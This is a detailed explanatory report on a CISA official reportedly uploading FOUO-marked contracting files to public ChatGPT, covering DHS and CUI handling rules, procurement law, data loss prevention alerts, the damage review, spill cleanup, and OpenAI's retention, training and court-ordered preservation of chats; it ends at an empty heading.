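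DHS set its rules for FOUO in Management Directive 11042, which it issued in May 2004 and revised in January 2005 as 11042.1. The original, *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004), defined FOUO as unclassified information whose unauthorised disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, federal programmes, or other operations essential to the national interest. It listed 11 kinds of information to treat as FOUO. Several could turn up in a contract file, such as information that could be sold for profit, or details of the department's servers, software versions and network connections.

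Any DHS employee or contractor could apply the marking to information of those 11 kinds, and managers could apply it to other material that originated under them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this after the revision in *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005), a letter to the secretary of homeland security. It complained that people could mark documents for an unlimited time, with no review or appeal, and called the definition of FOUO "a catch-all". POGO was campaigning against the directive, but the 2004 text supports its points about who could mark a document and for how long. An FOUO banner therefore means that somebody at DHS, possibly a contractor, marked the document as sensitive, whether after careful thought or out of habit.

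Before sharing an FOUO document, the holder had to decide that the recipient had a "need-to-know". DHS defined this as needing the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The recipient did not need a security clearance. A holder who was unsure had to ask a supervisor or the document's author.

DHS was fairly relaxed about how staff sent FOUO documents. They could use first-class post, an unsecured fax line or, if encryption was impractical, ordinary email. They could keep paper copies in a locked desk drawer. But DHS was much stricter about where the documents ended up. Staff could not send them to personal email accounts or post them on public websites, and any computer system that stored them needed formal security approval under federal and DHS standards.

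A personal email account is the destination in the directive most similar to public ChatGPT, because both take the file out of government systems and into a company's consumer service. The storage rule would be a problem for the uploads because DHS had approved ChatGPT only for public information and had then withdrawn that approval. This would be true even if, as a defender could argue, ChatGPT met the need-to-know test by assisting in a governmental function.

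### Whether the directive still applied in 2025

By 2025, DHS should have replaced FOUO. In *Executive Order 13556* (2010), President Barack Obama called the agencies' separate markings an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and created CUI to replace them. The National Archives, which runs the system, wrote the detailed rules in 32 CFR Part 2002, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016).

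DHS was slow to make the change. In *Homeland Security Acquisition Regulation; Safeguarding of Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a rule for its contractors, the department said it was "still in the process of implementing the CUI Program". It acknowledged that some of the policies on a DHS web page were older than CUI, but contractors had to follow them until new ones were ready. DHS had listed Directive 11042.1 on that page since at least 2016.

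Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, also listed Directive 11042.1 among the current policies its supplier had to follow in a February 2026 purchasing document, the *Clearview AI Statement of Work* (2026). This is modest evidence that the directive was still current, because the clause dates from 2015 and buyers often copy such text between contracts. Still, somebody had updated the same list to include a 2023 security policy and had left the directive in.

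The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, did not tell its members to start marking new documents as CUI instead of FOUO until 20 July 2026 (Barido, 2026, *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information*). The directive was therefore very probably still in force when Gottumukkala uploaded the files, although the National Archives' rules overrode it wherever the two conflicted.

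### FOUO, CUI and classified information

Officials classify information when they judge that its disclosure could damage national security, and they set the level according to how severe the damage would be. Neither FOUO nor CUI covers such information.

CUI has stricter requirements than FOUO, although people often treat it as a new name for the same thing. DHS could restrict a document as FOUO on its own judgement, but an agency can treat information as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to control that kind of information. Under the National Archives' rules, agencies may not restrict unclassified information on any other basis.

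If the uploaded files contained information in a CUI category, the CUI rules applied to them even though they carried an older label. Before sharing CUI with someone outside the executive branch, an official must reasonably expect that the recipient is authorised to have it and understands the basics of handling it. The agency should also sign an agreement with the recipient where feasible. An ordinary ChatGPT account seems unlikely to satisfy those conditions. The rules define "misuse" to include unintentional errors, so Gottumukkala could have misused CUI without meaning to.

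If the files contained nothing in a CUI category, DHS had a weak legal basis for restricting them by 2025. That would help Gottumukkala, but it would not have entitled him to ignore the marking. Under the National Archives' rules in eCFR's *CUI Program Management*, even someone who challenges a CUI designation should keep protecting the document until the agency decides. The same presumably applies to a document with an older marking.

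In March 2026, months after the uploads, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) explicitly prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into internet-connected AI systems that do not meet the standards for protecting it. ISOO, the part of the National Archives that oversees CUI, based its notice (ISOO, 2026) on the 2016 rules, which already governed where CUI could go when Gottumukkala uploaded the files.

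DHS had also been strict with its contractors. Its 2023 rule counted a spill of CUI onto a contractor's internal system as an incident. Contractors must report incidents within eight hours of discovering them, or within one hour if personal information is involved.

### Why the marking does not settle public release

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and an agency must release them unless one of the law's exemptions applies. An FOUO marking is not an exemption. DHS wrote in 2004 that staff had to review each request for marked documents case by case. According to eCFR, agencies must also decide whether to release CUI based on the document's content and the law's exemptions, whatever its marking.

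For contracting papers, the most relevant exemptions protect companies' confidential commercial information and the government's internal deliberations. An agency could therefore release one document marked FOUO in full, withhold another, and release a third with a few lines blacked out. In April 2025, CISA posted a redacted contracting document that explained why it had ordered engineering support from a single source (CISA, 2025).

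Some of the uploaded material may therefore have been releasable, which would reduce the possible harm. But an employee can't share a document before the review. Reviewers remove any sentence or price that can't be released, and ChatGPT would have received the whole file without those removals.

### What a contract file contains

A federal contract file grows as a purchase proceeds. It can start with a request for the product and an estimate of its cost, followed by the invitation to bid, the companies' offers, the evaluators' scores and the reasons for choosing the winner. After the award, the agency adds the signed contract, invoices and any later changes. The government publishes some of these papers and tightly restricts access to others.

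Two laws protect the most sensitive parts. The Procurement Integrity Act forbids officials from knowingly disclosing two kinds of non-public information before the government awards the contract concerned:

- **Contractor bid or proposal information** is what a company submits to win the contract, such as its prices, labour rates and confidential methods.
- **Source selection information** is what the government produces to choose a winner, such as its evaluation plans, rankings of bidders and assessments of their prices.

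An official who discloses either kind in return for something of value, or to give somebody a competitive advantage, can go to prison for up to five years. An official without such a motive can still face civil and administrative penalties under the Act.

The other law, 18 USC 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets and certain other confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to one year in prison and lose their jobs. The law still applies after the government awards the contract.

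It isn't publicly known whether Gottumukkala's files contained anything these laws protect, and the officials quoted in the coverage did not accuse him of breaking either law. If the files did contain bids, a violation would still depend on whether uploading them to a chatbot counts as disclosure and whether he knew what was in them.

### An invented example

In this invented example, CISA wants software to monitor 200,000 devices on government networks. Bids are due in two weeks, and Company A has already submitted its offer. The file contains four documents, and a cautious employee has stamped every page FOUO.

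| Document | Who would gain from seeing it | Harm that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Public award notice for the previous contract | Nobody, since anyone can already read it | None |
| CISA's internal cost estimate | Companies preparing bids | CISA pays more than it needed to |
| Company A's pricing | Company A's competitors | Company A loses the contract, or CISA pays more |
| Description of the network | Criminal hackers and foreign intelligence services | An attack becomes easier to plan |

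CISA estimates that the software will cost $50 per device, or $10 million in total. Company B planned to offer it for $36 per device, or $7.2 million. If Company B saw the estimate and expected little competition, it might raise its offer to just under $50. CISA could then pay up to $2.8 million more for the same software. Once CISA had awarded the contract, the estimate would be much less useful, though it might still help a company guess the next budget.

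Suppose Company A has bid $41 per device, or $8.2 million in total. If Company B learned this, it could raise its own offer from $36 to $40 and still be cheaper. Assuming price decides the contest, CISA would pay an extra $800,000. Or suppose Company B had planned to charge $44. It might now cut its price to $40 and take a contract Company A should have won. CISA would save $200,000 in that case, so the leak could hurt a company even while the government gained. Competitors could also use Company A's prices in later contests.

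The value of the network description is harder to estimate. If it named software versions and the connections between systems, a hacker could look for known flaws in those versions without first probing the network. It would not provide a password or open a connection by itself, and it would become less useful as CISA replaced the equipment. But if it helped someone break in, the damage could far exceed the cost of the software.

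These harms could occur only if a competitor or hacker obtained the document. The example concerns how useful each document would be to them, not how likely they would be to get it from OpenAI.

### How much "not classified" proves

All four documents in the example could be unclassified. Officials said Gottumukkala's files were not classified, which makes grave damage to national security less likely but does not rule out harm to a bidder, public finances or a network's security. DHS warned in its directive that exposing some FOUO information could lead to deaths or compromise an informant, and told staff to give such material extra protection. Nobody has suggested that the uploaded contracting papers were of that kind.

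Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs for *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) that contracting documents marked FOUO can expose suppliers, pricing and the systems that an organisation depends on. That is a fair description of what such documents can contain, but Seker was speaking generally and gave no details of the files Gottumukkala uploaded.

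Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who heads the company Forward Edge-AI, said that several unclassified documents might become more sensitive when combined, even reaching the "secret" level. This can happen if, for example, one contract names a security product, a second names the offices that use it and a third gives the date when support ends. A reader with all three would know when and where to attack. Gottumukkala reportedly uploaded more than one document, but they may have concerned unrelated purchases or repeated the same routine details.

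Neither the FOUO marking nor the lack of classification is strong evidence of how harmful the uploads were. If the files were typical contracting papers, the most likely harm was commercial, and it would have been greatest while companies were still bidding. CISA could make a stronger case that the harm was low, without publishing the files, by stating whether the contracts had already been awarded and whether the files included bids or network details.

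## What the security alerts and the DHS review show

The officials who described the uploads also said that security software flagged them and that DHS then looked into the possible damage. The alerts are fairly good evidence that files the software recognised as sensitive were being sent to ChatGPT, but poor evidence of harm, because such software detects a file as it is sent and cannot track what happens to it afterwards. DHS has published nothing from its review.

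### How software catches an upload

Neither CISA nor DHS has said which data loss prevention software checked its outgoing data or how its staff had configured it. Accounts differ on which agency's software it was. Freestone says DHS's systems detected the uploads, while others say CISA's own sensors did. But such products work in broadly similar ways, and Microsoft has published detailed instructions for its own, Purview.

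The software first needs access to the file. According to Microsoft, Purview can look for sensitive data in cloud services, email, employees' devices, browsers and network traffic. Where it looks matters because browsers encrypt what they send to ChatGPT. A program on the laptop or in the browser can read a file before encryption, but equipment on the network can read it only if the agency decrypts outgoing traffic. Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* recommends rules on both the device and the browser to catch people who copy, paste or upload sensitive content to AI sites.

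Next, the software identifies the destination, usually from its web address, and checks it against a list. Microsoft lets administrators restrict particular browsers and websites. Gottumukkala's exception may have changed only this list, so that he could open ChatGPT but the rules about content still applied.

Those rules can match a pattern, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number, or a phrase. FOUO documents should be easy to find by phrase because DHS told staff in its 2004 directive to print "FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY" at the bottom of the front cover and of every page containing FOUO information. Microsoft's *Preventing inappropriate distribution of security classified information*, a guide for Australian agencies, also covers government markings and includes uploads to cloud storage.

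Fingerprinting can detect sensitive documents that have no marking. An administrator gives the software a sensitive document or a standard form, and the software computes a compact pattern from the text. It then checks outgoing files for the same or a very similar pattern. For example, an agency could fingerprint its cost estimate template to catch unmarked estimates.

All these methods make mistakes. A search for the phrase would flag a training handout that explains what FOUO means, and it could miss a scanned contract if the software can't read text in images. Microsoft's software gives each match a confidence level, which agencies can adjust to reduce false alarms, according to *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, CISA's advice to other civilian agencies on configuring Microsoft's security tools.

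When a transfer matches a rule, the software may only log it, or it may warn the user or block the transfer. Microsoft also offers "block with override", which stops an upload unless the user chooses to go ahead. Administrators can set it to prompt the user for a business reason first.

### Why an alert may not stop a file

An alert means that a rule matched, but the file may still have gone through. When someone enters text into an outside web application, Microsoft records the event whether the rule allows or blocks it, so the same log can hold both completed and failed transfers.

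The uploads could have gone through because the agency had set its software only to record them, because Gottumukkala continued past a warning, or because his exception had switched off a block. The software might also have found the uploads only afterward, when the agency searched stored records.

CISA advises other agencies to block the sharing of sensitive information with anyone, but it accepts exemptions for "valid business justifications". The only items it says agencies must block are credit card numbers, taxpayer identification numbers and Social Security numbers. A contracting file with none of these numbers could leave an agency that blocked only these.

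The software may also have blocked the uploads when it raised the alerts, in which case nothing would have reached OpenAI. This seems unlikely, because the officials said that Gottumukkala uploaded the documents and that senior DHS officials went over them with him. Those senior officials would have had little damage to assess if the software had stopped everything. CISA could also have easily defended itself by saying the uploads were blocked, but its spokeswoman, McCarthy, did not say so in her published remarks.

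### July or August

One official said several alerts came in the first week of August, but McCarthy said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July. If "mid-July" means July 10 to 20, the alerts came 12 to 28 days after his last use. Data loss prevention software usually raises an alert within minutes or hours, so the gap needs an explanation.

Somebody may have discovered the July uploads in August, for example while working through a backlog of records or running a new rule over old data. This would explain why several alerts came close together and would fit the "internal audit" that Pandagle mentions without a source. But TechRepublic describes automated warnings from sensors, which sounds more like software reacting to events as they happened.

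Alternatively, Gottumukkala may still have been uploading files in August, in which case CISA's date is wrong or at least misleading. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* quotes McCarthy as saying that he "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception". She most likely meant that he did not use it again, although a very literal reading would allow for later use without the exception. But CISA blocked ChatGPT by default, so he could have kept using it on the agency's systems only if nobody had turned off his access. If he had used a personal phone or computer instead, the agency's sensors would probably not have detected the files.

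A mixture of the two is possible. He could have uploaded files until mid-July and then tried again in August, after the block returned. Each failed attempt might have set off an alert, and CISA might not count a failed attempt as use. The August alerts could then have led someone to look back and find the July uploads.

Someone may also have the date wrong. The officials' account appeared nearly six months after the alerts they described. Asianet Newsable reports that Gottumukkala's meetings with two CISA officials about the incident were also in August. An official who first heard of the uploads around then could have assumed that the alerts were just as recent. McCarthy did not say whether her date came from a log, the paperwork for the exception or Gottumukkala himself.

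If the uploads were discovered late, both sides could be right, but there is little direct evidence of this. Late discovery would also be awkward for CISA, because the "DHS controls" that McCarthy cited would have taken weeks to alert anyone to the files. Uploads in August would be worse for Gottumukkala, because they would contradict his agency's statement and might fall outside his exception.

The logs could settle most of this, because they normally record the time of a transfer separately from the time of an alert. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone uploaded a file on 15 July and a search of old records triggered an alert on 4 August. Officials would then give different months for the upload depending on whether they had seen the transfer record or only the alert.

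| Log entry | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Time of the transfer | Whether he uploaded anything after mid-July |
| Time of the alert | Whether the software found the upload late |
| Rule that matched, and when it took effect | Whether a new rule picked up old transfers |
| Action taken | Whether the software logged, warned about or blocked the upload, or let him override a block |
| Destination and account | Whether the file went to public ChatGPT, and through whose account |
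| File name and hash, a short code computed from the contents | How many different files there were, and whether one file caused several alerts |
| User and device | Whether he sent the file himself or someone else used his access |

### Who reviewed the uploads

A damage assessment is an inquiry into what information got out, who could have received it, and what harm it caused or could cause. According to TechRepublic, senior DHS officials wanted to know whether the uploads had damaged government security and whether they had violated department policies.

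Mazzara and McCord reportedly took part in the review for DHS. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Gottumukkala's meetings with Costello and Fisher at CISA were part of the same review or a separate matter within the agency.

The four had the right expertise between them. Mazzara and Fisher were lawyers who could interpret the rules, and McCord and Costello ran the information offices that could obtain the logs. But McCord and Costello also had a stake in the outcome. McCord had withdrawn approval for commercial chatbots that May, so he was assessing a possible violation of his own policy. Costello's office had reportedly granted the exception, so a finding that its terms were too loose would have reflected badly on him.

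Costello and Fisher also worked under Gottumukkala. TechRepublic reported that Gottumukkala later tried to remove Costello from his post and that other political appointees blocked the move, but it did not link the attempt to the uploads. Still, questioning the head of an agency is riskier for a subordinate than it was for Mazzara and McCord, who were department officials.

TechRepublic could not establish what conclusions, "if any," the review had reached, and Mediaite found no public report of the results. Grassley asked for an unredacted copy, but a formal report may not exist. The Department of Energy's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023) illustrates that not every security incident leads to a damage assessment.

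Staff at that department's headquarters first sort incidents by category. If they are still unsure after five calendar days, they must report the incident as Category A until an inquiry is complete. Security managers and the office that reported the incident then consider whether the information involved and the likelihood of compromise call for a damage assessment, a notification to Congress or both. These rules don't apply to DHS, but its officials could have similarly judged the risk to be low after a quick look and taken no further steps.

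### What the FOUO directive required

DHS's 2004 directive requires employees who learn of a loss, a suspected compromise or an unauthorised disclosure of FOUO information to report it immediately, and no later than the next working day. They must tell the document's originator and the local security official. If the incident involves a DHS computer system, the component's computer security incident response centre must also receive a report.

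An employee who saw an alert on Thursday 7 August 2025 and recognised an unauthorised disclosure would therefore have had until Friday to report it. The same time limit would have applied to Gottumukkala from the moment he realised he had made such a disclosure, even if it had triggered no alert.

If the originator requests an inquiry, the local security official or another person must investigate the incident's cause and effect and consider whether discipline is appropriate. TechRepublic described DHS policy as requiring an investigation after such exposures, but did not mention that the originator has to request it.

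This arrangement works badly when the person under suspicion runs the agency. If CISA's contracting staff wrote the documents, the originator was one of Gottumukkala's subordinates, and the local security official probably was too. The originator would have had to request an inquiry into their own boss, and the security official might have had to conduct it. An originator elsewhere in DHS would have been freer to request one.

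If staff followed the reporting rules, DHS should have a record of the incident. A DHS incident report from 2013 indicates what that record is likely to contain. The 2013 case involved someone who found they could open personal information and other potentially sensitive files in shared email folders. The department's security operations centre gave the case a number and a type, "Alteration/Compromise of Information", described its status and kept a log. A similar record from 2025 could show when security staff learned of the uploads and what they did about them.

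### Cleaning up a spill on another company's computers

Spillage is the transfer of information to a system not authorised to hold it, whether or not an outsider reads it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes a procedure for dealing with spillage, called IR-9. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards for agencies.

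IR-9 is easiest to follow when a spill stays inside the organisation. If an employee saves a secret file on an unclassified server, administrators can disconnect the server, erase the file and check the backups. CISA could not take these steps on OpenAI's computers.

| Step in IR-9 | What CISA or DHS could do alone | What they would need from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for the response | Appoint a security official | Nothing |
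| Identify the information | Collect the files and logs, and question Gottumukkala | Records of the uploads, if the agency's logs were incomplete |
| Alert the right people through a channel unconnected with the spill | Call them or meet in person | Nothing |
| Isolate the contaminated system | Cut off his access to ChatGPT and examine his laptop | Isolation of the copies on its servers |
| Remove the information | Have him delete the chats from his account | Deletion of the remaining copies, and confirmation of it |
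| Find other systems that the information reached | Check government devices and any documents that reused ChatGPT's answers | An account of its backups and other copies |
| Take any further action that the organisation has specified | Follow its own plan | Whatever the plan asks of outside companies |

The agency could have completed the first three steps without help, and the reported conversations with Gottumukkala about what he had uploaded would have helped with the second. It could clean up its own devices, but it needed OpenAI to finish isolation, removal and tracing. Deleting a chat from an account does not necessarily erase every copy, because the company's deletion rules determine what happens on its servers. Even if OpenAI agreed to remove everything, the agency would probably have had to trust that it had done so.

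NIST adds that an organisation should have controls for people who see spilled information without authorisation, such as making sure they know the rules that apply to it. CISA could brief its own staff, but it could not have briefed OpenAI employees without first learning from the company whether any of them had opened the files.

NIST also tells organisations to track and document incidents, so a record of this one could show which steps the agency completed and whether anyone asked OpenAI for help.

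### Alert, spillage, breach and harm

Coverage of the episode has used "leak", "exposure" and "breach" rather loosely. An alert, a spillage, a breach and harm are different events, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence for the alerts is fairly strong, although it comes from unnamed officials. All four described the alerts, and McCarthy did not deny them in her published remarks.

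Spillage probably occurred, meaning that the files reached OpenAI and public ChatGPT was not authorised to hold them. The officials' account supports the first condition. DHS's old rule limiting its use to public information supports the second, unless CISA can produce a valid exception for FOUO documents.

Calling the episode a breach has much less support. NIST uses that word for incidents involving personally identifiable information. Contracting files often contain people's names and contact details, but the officials did not say that these files did. In everyday use, a breach usually means that an outsider obtained the information. If the officials are right, OpenAI received the files, but no published evidence shows that anyone outside the company did.

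There is also no published evidence of harm. DHS's silence is hard to interpret, because the department might withhold a review that found serious damage or a reassuring one that confirmed the uploads. Harm could come to light in other ways, such as a company discovering that a competitor had seen its bid, but nobody has publicly reported anything of that kind.

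## Where the files went inside OpenAI

If the officials' account is right, OpenAI received complete copies of the contracting files. On default settings, it would have stored them until Gottumukkala deleted the chats, and it could have used them to train its models. OpenAI has not said publicly what it did with these files. Its general rules for uploads appear in its terms of use and privacy policy from the period, and in more detail on its help pages. It has revised the help pages since, so some details may have been different in July 2025.

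### From the browser to the answer

If an official with a consumer account had attached a contract to a chat on 15 July 2025, the browser would have sent OpenAI the whole file, even if the official wanted help with only one paragraph. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), which was updated that June and also has disclosures for US states, listed uploaded files among the content the company collects. OpenAI also collected details of the user's device and internet connection, and the date and time of each request. It may therefore have records that could settle whether the last upload was in July or August.

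ChatGPT would then have extracted the text. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, on every plan except Enterprise it kept a document's digital text and discarded the images. It could read a contract saved from a word processor, but perhaps not a scanned one, since a scan is an image. OpenAI would still have received the scan. ChatGPT can now read images in PDFs, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

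To answer a question about the file, ChatGPT adds the relevant passages to its context, the text it works from as it writes. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* says these passages stay available for the life of the conversation and that only the user can see them. ChatGPT may also repeat them in its answer. If the official asked for a summary of a company's bid, the summary would probably include the price, and OpenAI would then have the price in both the file and the chat.

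OpenAI kept an uploaded file for as long as the chat it belonged to, although files that went through its data analysis feature had a time limit that depended on the user's plan. If the user deleted the chat, OpenAI deleted the file within 30 days, but it could keep the file for security or legal reasons, or if it had already removed identifying details and separated the file from the user's account.

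The files may not have stayed on OpenAI's own computers or in the United States. OpenAI wrote in its privacy policy that it used servers in "various jurisdictions" and shared data with outside suppliers, including cloud and hosting companies. The suppliers could use the data only to do their work for OpenAI.

Users can now save a file to an area called Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not remove that copy, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anyone cleaning up a similar upload today would have to check for a saved copy as well as the chat.

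### Who at OpenAI could read them

On its current help page about consumer data, OpenAI says that a limited number of staff and contractors may look at users' content for four reasons:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to help a user or fix a fault;
- to handle a legal matter;
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

OpenAI may send selected content to contractors for labelling or safety work. It tells users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

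Nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee or contractor opened Gottumukkala's files. Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the company had tens of billions of chat logs. Anyone there was therefore unlikely to open a particular one unless something drew attention to it. OpenAI says it records all staff access to content. If it did so in 2025, it could probably tell DHS whether anyone had looked at the files.

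OpenAI limits this access to people with a "need-to-know", meaning people who need the content for the company's work. The FOUO directive uses the term for people who need the information for a government function. A contractor who rated ChatGPT's answers could therefore qualify under OpenAI's rule without qualifying under the department's.

### Whether OpenAI could train on them

OpenAI's terms of use, which took effect in December 2024, allowed it to use people's content to develop and improve its services (OpenAI, 2024). On consumer accounts, this included training its models unless the user opted out. Gottumukkala's chats were therefore eligible for training by default, though OpenAI would not necessarily select them.

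OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company tries to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. That effort might remove a contracting officer's name and phone number, but it would be less likely to remove a bid price or a server's software version, because neither is personal information.

The opt-out applies only to new conversations. If Gottumukkala had uploaded a file on 10 July and turned training off on 14 July, the earlier chat would still have been eligible for training. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or thumbs down.

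If OpenAI trained a model on the files, deleting the chats afterwards would not have undone the training. Other users would not necessarily have been able to get any of the text out of that model.

### How settings and versions change the path

OpenAI's rules in the summer of 2025 depended on the type of account and its settings. The API in the table is the connection other organisations use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The last column covers the court order that required OpenAI to keep some data it would normally have deleted.

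| Account or setting | How long OpenAI normally kept a chat | Training | Covered by the preservation order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, default settings | Until the user deleted it, then up to 30 days | Allowed | Yes |
| Consumer account, training turned off | Until the user deleted it, then up to 30 days | Not allowed, except after feedback | Yes |
| Consumer account, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Not allowed | Yes |
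| Team, later renamed Business | Until the user deleted it, then up to 30 days | Off by default | Yes |
| Enterprise or Edu | As long as the organisation chose, then up to 30 days | Off by default | No |
| API with zero data retention | Not kept | Off by default | No |

It isn't publicly known which row applied to Gottumukkala. The officials said he used public ChatGPT, which points to one of the first three rows, but neither they nor CISA have described his settings. If the "DHS controls" included turning training off, OpenAI should not have trained on the files unless he gave feedback.

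A temporary chat would have been the most cautious choice on a consumer account. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that such a chat stays out of the user's history, and that OpenAI does not train on it unless the user later saves it as a regular chat. But OpenAI still receives the file and may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

With an Enterprise account, CISA's administrators could have decided how long to keep chats, and OpenAI would not have trained on them by default. The agency could also have negotiated a contract, as Vought had advised. Consumer users accept OpenAI's standard terms, which in 2025 limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. Users also promised that they had "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to enter the material. Gottumukkala could not properly have promised that if his exception did not cover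 FOUO files.

OpenAI also offers US agencies a version called ChatGPT Gov, which it announced in January 2025. An agency can run it in its own Microsoft cloud. Like DHSChat, it gives the agency more control over where its files are stored. Both tools were designed for government work, though neither would have made it acceptable to upload every kind of sensitive document.

CISA's access to the chats could also depend on which email address Gottumukkala used for his account. OpenAI said it might tell an employer that an employee had opened an account with a work address. If the employer had a business account, OpenAI could move the employee's account into it, and the employer's administrators could then read the chats. If he used a personal address, CISA would probably have needed his help to see or delete anything.

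### The preservation order

Even if Gottumukkala deleted his chats that summer, OpenAI may have had to keep at least part of them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers believed that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats or use temporary ones (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*), in which case OpenAI's routine deletions were destroying evidence.

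In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang turned down a request to preserve all the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the data that users had wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her that it had done so or would. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included data that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

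OpenAI began keeping deleted and temporary chats in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order was therefore in force in mid-July, when CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT, and in early August, when an official says the alerts came.

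The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. The order could make OpenAI store a chat for longer, but the company said this did not change its training policies and that it could use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations.

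Its effect on Gottumukkala's chats depends on when he deleted them, if he ever did:

- **Deleted on 15 July.** OpenAI would normally have erased the chat by 14 August. The order was still in force, so OpenAI had to keep whatever the order covered.
- **Deleted on 7 August.** The normal limit was 6 September, so the result is the same.
- **Deleted on 10 September.** The normal limit was 10 October, but OpenAI's duty to set aside more data ended on 26 September. The result depends on how quickly OpenAI moved deleted chats into separate storage.
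- **Deleted in October or later.** The usual 30-day limit applied, unless OpenAI had another legal or security reason to keep the chat.
- **Never deleted.** The order made no difference, because OpenAI was already keeping the chat for him.

### Whether the order covered uploaded files

Wang did not define "output log data" in the order or mention uploaded files. In its terms of use, OpenAI called what a user provides "input" and what ChatGPT returns "output". An uploaded contract is input, so a literal reading of the order would leave it out. Belanger reported that the logs preserved only ChatGPT's outputs, which supports that reading.

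Some evidence also supports a broader reading of the order. Wang wrote about deleted "conversations", which normally include both sides of a chat. OpenAI told customers that it had to retain "consumer ChatGPT and API content", and its definition of content covers both input and output. But OpenAI was publicly arguing that the order went too far, so it had an incentive to describe the order broadly. When the two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to retain data, they referred only to "segregated data tables". That sounds more like database records than stored PDFs, though such records could include text taken from a file.

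The order probably did not require OpenAI to keep the original files, but it almost certainly covered ChatGPT's answers about them, which could contain some of the same information. If Gottumukkala had asked for a summary of a bid and then deleted the chat, OpenAI might have erased the bid but kept a summary that included the price.

### What OpenAI still held after September 2025

The news organisations and OpenAI agreed in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) that OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data had ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If Gottumukkala used ChatGPT in the United States, that exception would not have applied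 to him.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with internet domains listed by the news organisations. The list is mostly news and blog sites and includes no US government domains, so it would not have covered an account opened with a DHS email address. The news organisations could, however, ask to add more domains.

In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". That period includes both disputed dates for the uploads. It probably begins in April, before Wang's 13 May order, because chats deleted in the second half of April could still have been awaiting permanent deletion when the order was issued.

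Accounts conflict over who could see this data. OpenAI said that only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff had access, and that it would not give the data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". Less than two weeks earlier, Belanger had reported that the saved chats would "continue to be accessible to news plaintiffs". In the October agreement, the two sides provided for keeping the data but did not mention giving the plaintiffs access to it. OpenAI's statement is more specific, but the company was a party to the dispute and left itself room to change its position.

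The chats that the court is known to have ordered OpenAI to hand over are mostly or entirely too old to include Gottumukkala's. The first batch was a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Those logs probably also predate the uploads, since the publishers had been suing over such copying since 2023, but that depends on when OpenAI added the filter.

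By January 2026 the news organisations had asked the court to keep a preservation order in place and to find out whether OpenAI could recover chats it had already deleted. In March, Wang put off a decision on penalties. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions again in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them. It is unclear how the court has responded, or when OpenAI will be free to delete the data from 2025.

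### Whether anyone asked OpenAI to delete the files

Nobody has said publicly whether Gottumukkala, CISA or DHS asked OpenAI to delete the files, which was one of Grassley's questions.

Gottumukkala could have deleted the chats himself without contacting the company. In a formal request, DHS could also have asked whether OpenAI had selected the files for training. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI would have had to refuse to delete any material the order covered, but it could still have answered the question about training.

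## Whether other people could obtain the files

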